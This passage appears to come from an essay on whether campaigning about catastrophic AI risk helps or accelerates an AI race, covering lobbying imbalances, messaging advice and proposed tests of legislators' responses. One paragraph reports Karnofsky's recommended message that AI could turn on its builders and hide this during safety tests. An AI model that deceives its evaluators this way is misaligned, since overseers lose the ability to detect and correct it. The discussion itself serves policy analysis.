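The main reply to the race objection is that governments would have learned about advanced AI anyway. ChatGPT and DeepSeek made headlines without help from campaigners. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht expects AI to become far more prominent in politics once companies widely deploy human-level systems. If so, campaigners can't keep the subject quiet, but they can influence who explains it to politicians.

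At the moment, policymakers hear mostly from the AI industry, which had hundreds of meetings with British ministers for every one that ControlAI had. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. That is one advocate's guess, but it fits the imbalance in meetings.

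The reply that governments would find out anyway is strong, but it is weaker on when they would find out. A warning that starts a race three years early leaves three fewer years for safety research, even if the race was bound to happen. Without earlier writing about dangerous AI, for example, OpenAI might not have existed in 2015.

Karnofsky rejects the view that raising awareness has done more harm than good, and thinks the effect depends on the message. He considers it risky to tell people only that AI will be powerful, or only that it is dangerous. He recommends telling them that AI could turn on the people who build it and might hide this during safety tests. ControlAI roughly follows this advice by briefing lawmakers on the risk of extinction.

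*Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, on the website for Nate Soares's co-written book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes an official who thought the race to be first in AI might be "the race to be the first to lose control". On the same site, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?* warns campaigners against hiding their fear of extinction behind complaints about jobs or water, because people notice dishonesty. But messages about extinction motivated people least in the Social Change Lab's trial, so they may be the least effective at rousing voters, though they are also the least likely to start a race.

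Even an effective message about AI's dangers doesn't remove politicians' worries about rival countries. In the House of Lords, Lord Markham did not dispute the danger but worried more about North Korea. For politicians like him, evidence that China also fears advanced AI may matter more than another briefing on extinction, so the Qiushi essay is useful to Western campaigners whatever its author intended.

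### Evidence that could settle the argument

*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* counts 40 current members of the US Congress who have publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. Researchers could track how those members vote. The race objection would be much stronger if they supported a crash programme more often than similar members who have not discussed these topics, and the campaigners' case would be much stronger if they mostly supported limits.

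An experiment would give better evidence, because the politicians who speak up about AI may already be the cautious ones. Researchers could randomly give legislators one of three briefings: that AI will be powerful, that it could be dangerous in the wrong hands, or that it could destroy whoever builds it. The legislators would then choose among a national project to build superintelligence, compulsory testing, and a treaty with China. Schiff and Schiff's email experiment measured only legislators' engagement, not their policy choices.

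Leaders' next decisions will provide some evidence of whether political attention restrains AI development or speeds it up. If two rival countries agree on joint guardrails that let each check on the other, that would show that fear of superintelligence can lead rivals to show restraint. A hotline alone would not show this, because the countries could have one and still race. EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027 and could pay for more safety inspectors as well as more computers. If support for regulation falls among Republican voters over the next year but holds steady among Democrats, Trump's attempt to make the danger a partisan issue by calling it a "hoax" will probably have worked.
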